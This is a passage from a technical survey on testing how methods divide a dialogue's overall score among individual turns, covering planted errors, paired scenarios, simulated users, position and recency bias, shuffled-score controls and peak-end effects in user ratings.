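The *credit change* is the planted turn's credit in the bad copy minus its credit in the neutral copy. The *spill* is the sum of the absolute changes in credit at the other turns. The table shows an invented five-turn dialogue that scores 7 with a neutral third turn and 4 with a bad one.

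| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 (planted) | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Credit change | Spill | Hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods A and B, neutral | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | | | |
| Method A, bad | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| Method B, bad | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Flat credit, neutral | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | | | |
| Flat credit, bad | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 | 0.2 |

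Method A takes the whole loss of three points from the planted turn. Method B spreads the loss over the planted turn and the two after it, where the user's annoyance might show. Flat credit also falls at the planted turn, even though it ignores what the turns contain. The check should therefore compare the change in credit at the planted turn with the average change at the other turns. Credit at the planted turn falls by 3 points more than that average under method A, by 0.5 points more under method B, and by the same amount as the average under flat credit.

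A language model may also assign different credit each time it runs. Running it twice on the same neutral copy shows how large these differences can be.

### Fixed or regenerated later turns

Researchers must decide what follows the planted turn. If they leave the later turns unchanged, the copies differ only in the planted turn, and any spill comes from the method. But the dialogue may stop making sense. In the bad copy, the user might still thank the assistant for finding a morning train, and a method that reads the whole conversation could reasonably treat the thanks as evidence that the reply was good. A turn reward model avoids this problem at the planted turn because it sees nothing after it. Keeping later turns fixed therefore suits tests of the reward model better than tests of offline credit.

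The alternative is to let the assistant and a simulated user continue from the planted turn. The conversation stays coherent, but the user may notice the mistake and get it corrected, or the assistant may go on to book the wrong train. A mistake that the assistant corrects one turn later may barely lower the score. Score-faithful credit for it should then be close to zero, while judgment-faithful credit should still be clearly negative. The researchers need to decide beforehand which kind of credit they are testing.

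Regenerated conversations also vary by chance, so each version needs several continuations. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing failed software agents, has a useful control for this variation. It restores a run to an earlier point and replays it with a changed action. It then compares the result with a placebo replay that repeats the original action, as *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) explains.

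Without a placebo, a planted turn can be blamed for failures it didn't cause. Suppose a conversation succeeds in 80% of continuations from the original turn and 50% of continuations from the planted bad turn. If the bad turn never makes a failing conversation succeed, 20 of every 50 failures after it would have happened anyway, so blaming it for every failure would be wrong 40% of the time.

### Keeping or replacing the score

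If the bad copy keeps the old score of 7, a method whose credits must add up to the score can lower the planted turn's credit by 3 only by raising the other turns' credit by 3 in total, even if it has correctly found the only thing that changed. Spill is therefore a poor measure for such methods, though the hit rate still works. Keeping the old score is still useful because any fall in the planted turn's credit must then come from the text. But the old score no longer describes the conversation, so this design can't test whether credit is score-faithful.

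A new score should come from the same kind of source as the original, whether that is a user, an outside rater or a model, and researchers should report how much the score changed. If a model judge overlooks the wrong train and gives another 7, the score has not dropped, so a method that leaves the credits unchanged has not failed to explain it.

A new score can also change a turn's credit even if the method's assessment of the turn stays the same. SOTOPIA-RL's direct credit multiplies each turn's weight by the conversation's goal score. If the score falls from 7 to 4 and the weights stay the same, the credit for a turn with a weight of 0.9 falls from 6.3 to 3.6, and the credit for one with a weight of 0.2 falls from 1.4 to 0.8. The planted turn would appear to lose a lot of credit if it had the larger weight, so for this method it is better to compare the weights.

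### Balancing the positions

In ten-turn dialogues with one planted error each, a rule that always labels the last turn as the error finds 10% of the errors if they are spread evenly over the positions. If 40% of the errors are in the last turn, the rule finds 40% of them and might look better than a method that uses the content of the dialogue.

This has happened in published benchmarks. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined collections of failed agent runs in which a judge has to find the faulty step. Each step is one action or message by an agent, not a reply to a user. For two agents that work with video, always guessing the last step found 63.3% of the errors on average, while GPT-4.1 found 59.8%.

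If researchers discard some dialogues after planting errors, they have to balance the error positions in the set that remains, even if they chose the positions at random. Suppose they plant 100 errors at each of ten positions and keep only the dialogues that leave the user dissatisfied. The assistant has no chance to repair an error in its last turn, so 90 of those dialogues might remain, compared with 15 at each earlier position. The error would then be in the last turn in 40% of the 225 remaining dialogues.

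*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) plants errors at uniformly random steps and keeps the runs that fail. It then draws subsets with errors in the first, middle or last third of the run, because the errors in a human-labeled collection tend to come early. An even spread is the best default for checking credit, even if real mistakes cluster, because a method that always guesses the same position gains no advantage. Researchers can still report the hit rate at each position and weight the rates to match where mistakes occur in real conversations.

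### Paired scenarios that differ in one fact

A bad version of a turn is usually worded differently from a good one, so a method could identify it by its wording alone. Changing a fact elsewhere in the conversation avoids this, because the same reply can then be right in one copy of the conversation and wrong in the other.

Kang and colleagues built 180 pairs of scenarios for their benchmark HICO-Bench. The two scenarios in a pair share the same public information but differ in one private fact, chosen so that no plan is correct in both. In a pair about a client pitch, Maya can attend in one scenario but not in the other, and Leo may present only if she can't. The reply "I'll present" is good after Maya has said she can't come, and bad after she has said she can. Other pairs concern splitting bills, approving requests and scheduling meetings.

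They use the pairs to train agents with Paired-Credit Policy Optimization (PaCPO), the method from the first section that asks for a tentative plan after each turn. The agent plays the same role in both versions against a fixed partner, and a program checks the plans from both versions against the facts of both. Let M_ij be 1 if the plan formed in version j satisfies the conditions of version i, and 0 if not. The *paired credit* in version i is

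d_i = M_ii − M_ij, where j is the other version.

The value is 1 if the agent's plan fits its own version and the plan from the other version doesn't, and 0 if both plans fit or neither does.

PaCPO sets d_i to zero until the agent has access to the differing fact in both conversations, either from its own role card or because the partner has revealed it. A language model reads the training dialogues and marks when the partner reveals the fact. This *disclosure gate* prevents the comparison from counting before the agent has the information to identify which version it is in.

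The two checks combine into a potential, Φ_t = 0.25 M_ii + 0.10 d_i, calculated after turn t. The credit for a turn is

r′_t = r_t + Φ_t − Φ_(t−1)

where r_t is the original reward, which is zero until the final turn. There it equals R = 0.8F + 0.2I. F is 1 if both sides recorded the same workable plan, and I is 1 if a language model judges that the conversation supports it. The potential is zero at the start and after the final turn, so the changes cancel and the credits add up to R.

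Suppose that after his first turn Leo plans to present, though he doesn't yet know whether Maya can attend. Maya then tells him whether she can, he adopts the right plan at his second turn, and both record that plan at the end, so R is 1.

| | Φ after turn 1 | Φ after turn 2 | Credit for turn 1 | Credit for turn 2 | Credit for final turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya can't attend | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
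| Maya can attend | 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Leo's first turn can be identical in both versions, but it earns 0.25 in one and nothing in the other. The difference is luck, because he had no way of knowing which plan would work. The gate doesn't prevent this because it applies only to the paired credit, not to the 0.25 for a workable plan. A human judge who thinks Leo should have asked first would mark both turns down equally.

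The formula can also blame the wrong turn. If Leo falsely claims at turn 1 that his manager has approved the change, the conversation may fail the check on support, which lowers R to 0.8. Unless the false claim changes the tentative plans, the whole loss falls on the final turn, whose credit drops from 0.65 to 0.45. Credit for a useful question can also come late. The program requests a plan right after Leo's turn, before Maya answers, so the benefit of his question appears only at his next turn. Training reduces these errors somewhat because the algorithm passes part of later rewards back to earlier turns.

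After training with PaCPO, an 8-billion-parameter model succeeded on 68 of 240 test tasks, compared with 49 before training and 63 after training with GRPO. When Kang and colleagues shuffled the credit among the turns, the model succeeded on 63. They take the drop as a sign that the timing of credit matters, but five tasks is only about 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4 if the two results are independent, and each method had only one training run. The result is therefore weak evidence that the credit goes to the right turns.

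The pairs could be a good test of other methods, although Kang and colleagues don't use them that way. Researchers could write a conversation for each version, have Maya reveal in it whether she can attend, and insert the same reply from Leo in both. The redistribution method would receive each transcript with its score, and it should give Leo's reply more credit where the reply fits. A method that considers the reply by itself can't pass, because the reply is identical. The program that checks plans also provides the right answer without a judge. In a small review, two expert annotators agreed with its decisions on all 48 dialogues. This test isn't suitable for PaCPO's own credit, which is calculated from the same checks.

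Conversations generated by an agent would be less useful. In training, only 766 of the 1,378 turns with an open gate and two valid plans had nonzero paired credit. At the rest, the two plans were equally good or equally bad. The share with nonzero credit ranged from 35% for booking shared equipment to 74% for agreeing on a quantity. Researchers who write the replies themselves can make sure that one reply in each pair is clearly better. The design also needs outcomes that a program can check, and Kang and colleagues note that emotional support often has no such outcomes.

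### Simulated users with recorded states

*EIBench* can cover emotional conversations. Its 2,222 scenarios involve comforting someone, resisting pressure, repairing trust after a mistake or building rapport. A language model plays the user and updates two numbers after each reply, one for negative emotion and one for the relationship, both from 0 to 100. At the end, a formula compares each number with its values in three reference states set for the scenario. It gives 0 for the starting state, 1 for a realistic good outcome and −1 for a clear failure, then averages the results for the two numbers.

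The recorded changes can serve as turn effects that a redistribution method has to recover. In the invented example below, a good outcome would be 30 for negative emotion and 50 for the relationship. The final score is 0.78.

| | Start | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | 80 | 60 | 75 | 40 |
| Relationship | 10 | 20 | 15 | 40 |
| Turn reward in *EIBench* | | 0.15 | −0.10 | 0.30 |
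| Contribution to final score | | 0.33 | −0.21 | 0.66 |

*EIBench* calculates its turn reward by dividing the fall in negative emotion and the rise in the relationship by 100 and averaging the results. These rewards don't add up to the score. They would if each change were divided by the distance from its starting value to its good outcome (50 and 40 here), as long as both numbers stay within those ranges. A test would hide both numbers from the method, give it only the transcript and the score of 0.78, and check whether it finds that the second reply did harm. If the researchers planted that reply, the recorded change also confirms that it had the intended effect.

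These effects are known only in the sense that the simulator recorded them. *EIBench* reports that the updates are noisy, and each of its two simulators inflated its own model's scores. The model that divides the score should therefore come from a different family than the simulator. The ranking of dialogue models under the main simulator correlated at 0.82 with a ranking from human comparisons, but both rankings compare whole models, not individual turns. A reply's immediate effect can also be a poor measure of its quality. All 15 tested models scored below zero in the scenarios about resisting pressure, where even a reply that rightly refuses a request may annoy the user.

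The recorded changes do help in training. *EIBench* subtracts each dialogue's average turn reward from the reward for each turn, then adds the result to the usual GRPO signal. The subtraction lets the rewards shift credit between turns without favouring whole dialogues. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored +22.4 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with +10.0 without the subtraction and −4.9 without the turn rewards.

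### Repeated continuations as a reference

Researchers can rely less on a simulator's assessment of a single reply if they run the conversation to the end many times. *TreeHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026) defines the quantities needed for agents that answer questions with a search tool. V(h) is the probability of success from a history h when the agent continues normally. Q(h, u) is the probability of success if the agent first makes decision u. Q − V measures how much that decision helps compared with what the agent would do on average. It is one version of the difference Δ_t that defines score-faithful credit, with the agent's typical reply as the alternative.

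To get a reference value for a turn, researchers would continue the dialogue many times from just before the turn and many times from just after it, then take the difference in average scores. If success is about 50% likely, 20 continuations from each point give a 95% interval of ±31 percentage points for that difference. Narrowing it to ±10 takes about 190 from each, so this method is practical for a few dozen turns but not for a whole training set. The reference value also depends on the simulated user and on whatever scores the conversations.

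The continuations must be an unselected sample, or the analysis must correct for the selection. Mukherjee and colleagues choose promising continuations more often to get informative training examples. Suppose an agent makes two decisions equally often, and they lead to success 90% and 10% of the time, for a true average of 50%. If the better decision is sampled three times as often, the observed average is 70%. Weighting each continuation in inverse proportion to its chance of selection restores the 50%. Mukherjee and colleagues use such weights to calculate credit, but they judge the result by the trained agent's answers, not against a reference value.

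### Tasks with known turn rewards

Researchers can avoid estimating turn effects by using a task in which a program defines them. The program calculates a reward for every turn, but the redistribution method receives only the sum. For example, an assistant might need three details to book a table. The program gives it 2 points for each new detail it obtains, takes away 1 point for each repeated question and gives 0 otherwise. A six-turn dialogue with rewards of 2, 0, 2, −1, 2 and 0 then has a score of 5, and researchers can compare the credit inferred for each turn with its actual reward.

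This is a fair test of whether a method can solve the basic problem, and a method that fails it is unlikely to do better with real users. But the score is a sum of turn rewards by construction, which favors regression methods such as RRD because they assume this. A second version can remove that advantage by giving 6 points if the assistant obtains all three details and 0 otherwise. Removing any one of the three successful turns then lowers the score by 6, so the separate effects add up to 18 although the score is 6. Shapley-based credit would give each of the three turns 2 points. A method that does well only on the first version may have trouble with real conversations, where one poor turn can spoil a user's opinion of the rest.

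### Planted faults in agent runs

The largest collections of planted errors come from research on agents, where developers want to know which step made a task fail. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) assembled over 2,000 labeled failures in two ways. In successful runs, a program corrupted a randomly chosen step and let the agents continue. If the run then failed, they labeled the corrupted step as the cause. In failed runs, a language model with access to the correct answer proposed a better action at each step in order, and they labeled the earliest step where the replacement led to success.

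The labels from failed runs are less certain. A model with access to the answer might improve an early, harmless step so much that the agents avoid a mistake they would otherwise have made later. The label would then fall on a step that contained no mistake. The same thing could happen in dialogue if researchers rewrote turns one by one to see which rewrite raises the score.

A larger collection, Who&When Pro, has 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks. *ReCast* (2026), which uses the collection's text runs for training and testing, reports that every run originally succeeded and was kept only if a planted error made it fail. *Aegis* (2025) also starts from successful runs and plants errors by either altering what an agent reads before it acts or replacing its output. Keeping only failures ensures that the error could change the outcome, but it excludes mistakes that the agents repaired,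 where judgment-faithful and score-faithful credit should differ most.

*ReplayRCA* scores a system's choice of decisive step by what happens when that step is changed and the run continues, so it needs no fixed label. Researchers could test dialogue credit in a similar way. They would regenerate the turn with the least credit, continue the conversation and check whether its score rises more than it does after regenerating a randomly chosen turn. This tests credit on an assistant's own mistakes, so researchers don't have to plant any.

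### Whether planted errors are easier to find

Xu and Gao made the best direct comparison, testing several methods on AFTraj, which contains 108 planted and 55 natural failures. The methods processed each run step by step and had to flag the first faulty step. The table shows how often they identified the right one.

| Method | Planted errors | Natural errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier, words of one step only | 65.7% | 20.0% | 45.7 |
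| Trained classifier, internal states of Qwen3-8B | 77.8% | 30.9% | 46.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, prompted | 63.9% | 54.5% | 9.4 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 48.1% | 54.5% | −6.4 |

Planted errors were far easier than natural ones for the two classifiers, which had trained on similar runs. Among the language models that only received a prompt, some did slightly better on planted errors and others on natural ones. But the planted and natural failures also came from different mixes of tasks, since all the coding failures were planted and most failures of tool-using agents were natural. Among the 68 failures of tool-using agents alone, the classifiers' differences shrank to 12.5 and 8.5 points, and neither was clearly different from zero.

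Xu and Gao therefore ran a further experiment on 468 failures of tool-using agents. A classifier that read a step's words found 64.2% of the planted errors, while one that received only features such as the step's length and position found 44.6%. For natural errors, the figures were 58.1% and 63.1%. The words of a single step were thus more useful than these features for finding planted errors, but not for finding natural ones.

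Planting can leave even plainer traces. One of the agents in Who&When Pro writes down its reasoning before each action, but after a planted error its reasoning fields are empty. In 310 of 311 runs, the last step with reasoning was the faulty one. Xu and Gao fine-tuned small language models on these runs, and the models found at least 99.7% of the errors, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1. When Xu and Gao filled the empty fields with plausible reasoning, the share of errors found fell by 31 to 99 percentage points for the fine-tuned models and by at most 9 for the two prompted models tested this way. A planted turn in a dialogue could stand out in a similar way if a person writes it and a language model writes all the others.

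*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides a less direct comparison. It tests the same methods on CORRECT-Error, which has 2,226 runs with planted errors, and on human-labeled failures. With GPT-4o as the judge, the best method found 59.5% of the planted errors and 38.6% of the errors in a human-labeled set with runs of similar average length. Five of the six methods that used GPT-4o did better on the planted errors. Part of the difference must come from the length of the runs, because the median run in two of CORRECT-Error's seven groups has only two turns, and a random guess in such a run is right half the time.

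Natural errors may be harder to identify than planted ones because the steps after a mistake often look worse than the mistake itself, since they contain error messages and failed retries. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues correct for this by passing part of a later step's error score back to the steps it drew on. With one language model, the correction raised accuracy on the human-labeled set from 39.2% to 47.6%, but on planted errors only from 61.4% to 61.8%. Planted errors may stand out enough that later steps rarely distract from them. If so, a method could score well on planted turns and still assign the penalty for an assistant's own mistakes to later turns.

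People may not notice signs that an error was planted. *CORRECT* (2025), which introduced CORRECT-Error, showed labelers a mixture of planted and genuine failures. They took 47.1% of the planted failures for genuine and recognised only 42.3% of the genuine ones. The paper concludes that the planted errors are effectively indistinguishable from real failures. But the labelers were classifying whole runs, and a model might still find traces of planting in the faulty step. Rewording may not remove such traces. After another language model had paraphrased the reasoning at the faulty step, Xu and Gao's word classifier still found the error in 273 of 285 runs. Xu and Gao couldn't tell whether the classifier was detecting signs of planting or a mistake that was obvious from the step alone.

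Researchers can quickly check planted dialogues by training a similar classifier to pick out planted turns from the words of one turn at a time, then testing it on other dialogues. If it does much better than chance, they should rewrite the turns or use pairs in which the same reply is right in one copy and wrong in the other. They should also keep planted dialogues out of the data used to fit a redistribution method. Dialogues with bad planted turns tend to have low scores, so a regression on those scores would learn to give negative credit to any trace of planting. The hit rate would then rise without the method getting better at finding an assistant's own mistakes.

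## Testing whether credit follows content, position or the score

A redistribution method can find planted turns in the middle of a dialogue and still have a *recency bias*, giving late turns more credit, positive or negative, than their content warrants. Measures of agreement can miss this bias when judges also rate late turns higher. These measures also don't show whether the method used the conversation score at all. Keeping the words the same, researchers can move turns to test for recency bias and change the score to test whether the method uses it.

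### How late turns gain credit they haven't earned

Credit based on changes in a forecast can arrive a turn late, as it did in the refund session. Suppose a user's printer has stopped working, and a model initially predicts a 0.5 chance that the user will end up satisfied.

| Turn | What happens | Prediction after the turn | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant asks which printer it is | 0.50 | 0 |
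| 2 | The assistant suggests a restart | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | The user says the restart didn't help, and the assistant asks about error messages | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 4 | The assistant explains how to reinstall the driver, which fixes the problem | 0.45 | +0.05 |
| 5 | The user confirms that it works, and the assistant replies "Glad to help" | 0.90 | +0.45 |

Turn 4 contains the fix but gets only 0.05, because the dialogue up to that point doesn't show whether the fix will work. Turn 5 is a courtesy but gets 0.45, because the user has just confirmed that the fix worked. The model likewise penalizes turn 3 for the failed advice at turn 2.

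Predicting again right after each user message would correct this example. If the prediction falls to 0.40 when the user reports the failed restart and rises to 0.90 when they confirm the repair, researchers can assign each change to the preceding reply. Turn 2 then gets −0.10, turn 4 gets 0.50 and turn 5 gets nothing. The correction fails if the user reports the result several messages later, or if the assistant had nothing to do with it, for instance because a colleague repaired the printer.

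The last turns may also get credit because it is left over. PaCPO gives the final turn whatever the earlier turns have not received, and RUDDER adds its correction for prediction error at the end. If the printer's owner was satisfied, the true outcome is 1, and the missing 0.10 goes to the end of the conversation. A language model could also assign leftover credit this way. The prompt in *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* gives the session score at the start and repeats it at the end as the required sum of the credits. If the model assigns credit in order and its running total falls short, it can most easily make up the difference in the last few utterances. Researchers can check for this by removing the sum requirement from the prompt and seeing whether the last turns lose credit.

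Another source is *discounting*, a standard technique in reinforcement learning that multiplies a reward by a number γ, slightly below 1, for every step between an action and the reward. With γ = 0.9 and a score that arrives after the tenth turn, the last turn gets the full score and the first gets 0.9⁹ (about 39%) of it, regardless of what either turn contained.

Finally, a model may learn a trend from the turn number. Liang and colleagues give the model that number as an input, but a model that reads the dialogue so far can also infer it from the length of the text. The turn number can then help predict the score, because good conversations may last longer. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2022) studied people who sent questions to human agents acting as a search assistant. Satisfying dialogues averaged 3.15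 agent turns and unsatisfying ones 2.62.

The same data can bias turn rewards towards late turns under IRCR and towards early turns under a regression. Suppose conversations of two, three and four turns are equally common and have average scores of 6, 7 and 8. IRCR gives every turn its conversation's score, so a reward model that uses only position learns the average score of the conversations that reach each turn. This is 7 for the first two turns, 7.5 for the third and 8 for the fourth. A regression fits turn rewards that add up to the score, so it gives the first two turns 6 between them and the third and fourth 1 each.

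### Plotting, moving and adding turns

The easiest test is to plot the average credit and the average human mark at each position. If the marks stay level while the credit climbs, the method probably gives late turns too much credit. Researchers should plot short and long dialogues separately, because only long dialogues have later positions, and a combined curve would mix the effects of position and length. Counting positions from the end as well as from the start makes a jump at the last turn easier to see.

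Moving or adding turns gives better evidence of whether position caused the pattern than a plot does, because a plot can't rule out that late turns differ from early ones in ways the judges missed. The table shows what to expect if each mechanism acts alone.

| Source of late credit | Plot by position | Same turn moved later | Neutral closing turns added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed prediction | Peaks one turn after the turns that judges rate highest | Little change if the user's reaction moves too | Little change |
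| Remainder | Jumps at the last turn | Changes only if the turn becomes the last | The jump moves to the new last turn |
| Discounting | Rises smoothly | Credit rises | All the original turns shrink by the same factor |
| Turn index | Follows the learned trend | Follows the trend | The new turns continue the trend |

Moving a turn makes sense only where order doesn't matter. A user might make unrelated requests for a museum's opening hours, a currency conversion and a synonym. Researchers can rearrange these requests if each one moves with the assistant's reply and the user's reaction to it. They should keep the conversation score the same in every version, so that any change in credit comes from the order.

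In the invented example below, reply A is good, B is mediocre and C is wrong. The researchers use the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, so each reply appears once in each position.

| | Credit when first | Credit when second | Credit when third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Reply B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Reply C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Credit rises by 1 for each step up in quality and by 1 for each place later in the conversation. In the order ABC, the two effects cancel, so all three replies get 2. Someone who saw only this order would conclude that the method divides the score equally. In the order BCA, the good reply gets 4 and the other two get 1 each, so the method appears good at finding the best turn. Separating the two effects requires averaging over all three orders.

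With these three orders, B never directly follows C, so an effect of the preceding reply could be mistaken for an effect of content or position. Using all six orders avoids this. Human ratings may also depend on neighbouring turns. *Investigating Cognitive Effects in Session-level Search User Satisfaction* (2019), a laboratory study of people doing complex web searches, found that satisfaction with one query depended partly on the other queries in the session. Judges should therefore rate the replies again in each order, with different judges for each.

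Adding neutral closing turns is simpler and works with almost any dialogue. Researchers append a few turns such as "Bye" and "Have a nice day", keep the score unchanged, and calculate the share of the total credit that goes to the new turns. If credit follows content, that share should be close to zero. If a method splits the score evenly across turns, adding two closing turns to a six-turn dialogue with a score of 6 reduces the credit per turn from 1 to 0.75, and the new turns receive 25% of the total.

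Flat credit fails this test even though it doesn't favour late turns, so the test needs a control that adds the same number of greetings at the start. If the greetings get as large a share of the credit as the goodbyes, the method credits turns regardless of content. If the goodbyes get much more, it favours late turns. The test can also miss a bias. In the printer example, a sixth turn after "Glad to help" would leave the prediction at 0.90 and get no credit, even though 0.45 had already gone to the wrong turn.

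### Separating judgment from position in existing dialogues

Many conversations don't allow rearrangement because each turn depends on the one before. Researchers can then use a regression to estimate how credit depends on human marks and position together:

credit = a_d + b × mark + c × position + error

The constant a_d differs for each dialogue, so b and c describe differences within dialogues. If b is close to zero and c is large, credit follows position. A remainder causes a jump at the last turn that a straight line would fit badly, so a separate term for that turn is useful. The regression needs dialogues in which marks and position vary separately. In the order ABC, quality falls by one step at each place, so the two effects can't be separated using that dialogue alone.

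A partial correlation gives similar information in a single number. It measures the relation between credit and judgment that remains after removing what each shares with position in a straight-line relation. Suppose that, within dialogues, credit correlates with judgment at 0.35 and with position at 0.6, and judgment correlates with position at 0.3. The partial correlation is

(0.35 − 0.6 × 0.3) / √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.3²)) = 0.17 / 0.763 = 0.22

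If position were the only connection between credit and judgment, their correlation would be 0.18, the product in the numerator. Position could therefore account for about half of the observed 0.35. The same formula gives a partial correlation of 0.55 between credit and position with judgment held constant, so in this example credit follows position much more closely than it follows judgment.

The partial correlation of 0.22 may be too low for two reasons. First, errors in the human marks weaken their correlations with both credit and position. If the marks have a within-dialogue reliability of 0.6, correcting for these errors raises those correlations to 0.45 and 0.39, and the partial correlation to 0.30. Second, holding position constant removes credit that late turns deserved. If assistants usually solve the problem near the end, a method that correctly credits the solutions will give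 late turns more credit, and the partial correlation will exclude part of that success. It is best to report both the ordinary and partial correlations.

The partial correlation can also be too high if the effect of position isn't linear. For example, if a method and the judges both favour the first and last turns, credit and marks may have no linear relationship with position and still agree only because of it. With enough dialogues, subtracting the average credit and average mark at each position, instead of fitting a line, corrects for this.

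### Giving the method a false score

Credit can depend on a turn's content without depending on the conversation score. To test a language model that divides the score among turns, researchers can run it again on the same transcript with a false score. For LLM-GELI, they would have to change the number in both places where it appears in the prompt. The best source of false scores is other conversations, because swapping scores keeps their overall distribution realistic.

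Giving the model a false score will change the total credit, since the prompt asks for credits that add up to the score, but it may not change how the turns rank. If the model responds to a lower score by subtracting the same amount from every turn, the score has affected the size of the credits but not their ranking. Repeated runs with the true score show how much the ranking varies by chance. Suppose the credits from two such runs have an average within-dialogue rank correlation of 0.80. A correlation of 0.79 between runs with true and false scores would then mean that the score has almost no influence on the ranking, while 0.45 would mean that it has a large one.

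This test is unsuitable for conversations in which the assistant made one blatant mistake and did everything else adequately, because that turn is the obvious one to blame whether the user gave a 3 or a 5. The most informative conversations contain both an excellent reply and a poor one, so that the transcript fits either a high or a low score. The excellent reply should get the largest positive credit when the score is 9, and the poor reply should get the largest negative credit when it is 2.

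A change in the order shows that the model used the score, but the model may have used it badly. If a conversation without faults gets a score of 2, a language model may produce false reasons to blame harmless replies. To test whether the score helps, researchers need reference values for the turns, for example from planted turns or repeated continuations. They also need the no-score baseline as a third condition. The figures below are invented.

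| Score given to the model | Pairwise accuracy against reference values |
|---|---|
| True | 0.70 |
| None | 0.68 |
| False | 0.62 |

The model depends on the score, because a false score lowers its accuracy by 0.08. But the true score raises accuracy by only 0.02 over no score, so comparing only the true and false conditions would greatly overstate the score's usefulness.

A language model that doesn't use the score can still assign credit that matches human judgments of individual turns, because it can identify good replies without it. But it would assign the same credit if the user had hated the conversation, so that credit can't explain why the user gave this score.

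The difference matters most when users' reasons are hard to see in a transcript. Chu and colleagues examined 33 dialogues in which the user's overall rating and the outside annotators' rating differed by at least 2 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The user gave the lower rating in 29 of them. The most common reason users gave was that replies were too short to be useful (8 dialogues), followed by replies that were too long (3). In two dialogues the agent had been too slow to answer, which the text alone would not show. A model that uses the overall score could at least reassess replies that seem acceptable when the score is low, though it might still attribute the low score to the wrong ones.

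### Training on shuffled scores

The corresponding test for methods that learn from many scored dialogues, such as RRD, RUDDER and GELI, is to train them on shuffled scores. The researchers reassign the scores at random among the training conversations, retrain the method with the same settings, and measure its agreement with the human marks. They repeat this with many shuffles because any one shuffle will create accidental links between content and score. These links differ in direction from shuffle to shuffle, so they average out.

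Suppose the method reaches a within-dialogue correlation of 0.30 with the real scores. When the scores are shuffled among conversations 19 times, the correlation averages 0.18 and reaches at most 0.24. The real scores therefore give the highest of 20 correlations, which would happen by chance one time in 20 if the scores made no difference (p = 0.05). But only about 0.12 of the correlation depends on which conversation got which score. The other 0.18 must come from something else, which in GELI could be the facial expressions, since the shuffling leaves them in place.

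Credit could also come from position. Shuffling removes any link between length and score, so if the average score is 7, conversations of every length will average about 7. A regression that responds only to position then fits best by giving the first two turns a total of 7 and later turns nothing, which is a strong preference for early turns even though the scores were shuffled. RRD's penalty on variance within a dialogue would flatten this pattern. RUDDER instead puts nearly all the credit that varies between conversations in the correction at the end, because a predictor that has learned nothing makes the same prediction after every turn.

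Researchers should also plot credit by position for the versions with shuffled scores. Shuffling scores only among conversations of the same length preserves the link between length and score, so the comparison isolates the effect of content. If users contributed several conversations each, shuffling within each user's conversations also preserves the differences between generous and strict raters.

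A language model prompted to divide a dialogue's score among its turns has no such training to repeat. The researchers can instead give it false scores and train a new turn reward model on the credits it assigns. If the new reward model agrees with the judges as well as the original does, the original learned nothing useful from the scores.

### People's own ratings may favour endings

So far, late credit has counted as an error unless the late turns were better. But the conversation score may itself depend especially on how the conversation ended. The *peak-end rule* holds that people judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its last one. Laws of UX's *Peak–End Rule* traces the idea to a 1993 study by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, in which people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds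 while the water warmed slightly. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it contained more discomfort in total.

This complicates the test that adds closing turns. If a conversation ended badly, a few pleasant exchanges afterwards might raise the user's score. Some credit for "Have a nice day" would then correctly reflect its effect on the score.

Several studies of dialogue and search suggest that endings influence overall ratings. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers chat with one of four chatbots, mark each of the bot's six replies as engaging, human-like or interesting, and then rate the bot from 1 to 5. When they regressed the final rating on the marks, later replies generally had larger coefficients, which they describe as a possible recency bias. Each bot had about 68 rated conversations. Early replies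 were mostly greetings, which reveal little about a bot's quality, so later replies may have had more influence partly because they contained more to judge.

Siro and colleagues (2022) similarly report that a successful suggestion in the last of the three rated turns had more weight in the overall impression than the turns before it.

In web search, each query and its results take the place of a turn. *Correlation Between System and User Metrics in a Session* (Jiang and Allan, 2016) analysed 80 search sessions by 20 people, with an average of 4.9 queries per session. It scored each query's results by their relevance and compared these scores with the searchers' ratings of their own performance and of the task's difficulty. The table shows the Pearson correlations.

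| Quality of results for | Rated performance | Rated difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| First query | 0.26 | −0.18 |
| Last query | 0.37 | −0.44 |
| Best query | 0.27 | −0.19 |
| Worst query | 0.35 | −0.36 |
| Average of all queries | 0.35 | −0.33 |

The last query predicted both ratings slightly better than the average of all queries, and the worst query mattered more than the best. With 80 sessions, though, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.1. The gap between the first and last queries could easily be due to chance for performance and is only moderately convincing for difficulty. The 2019 laboratory study of complex searches also found that satisfaction with a session correlated most strongly with the last query.

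These correlations might reflect what late turns achieve rather than how well people remember them. People often stop searching when they have found what they need or given up, so the last query tends to decide whether the task succeeded. The same is true of a recommendation that ends a dialogue because the user accepts it.

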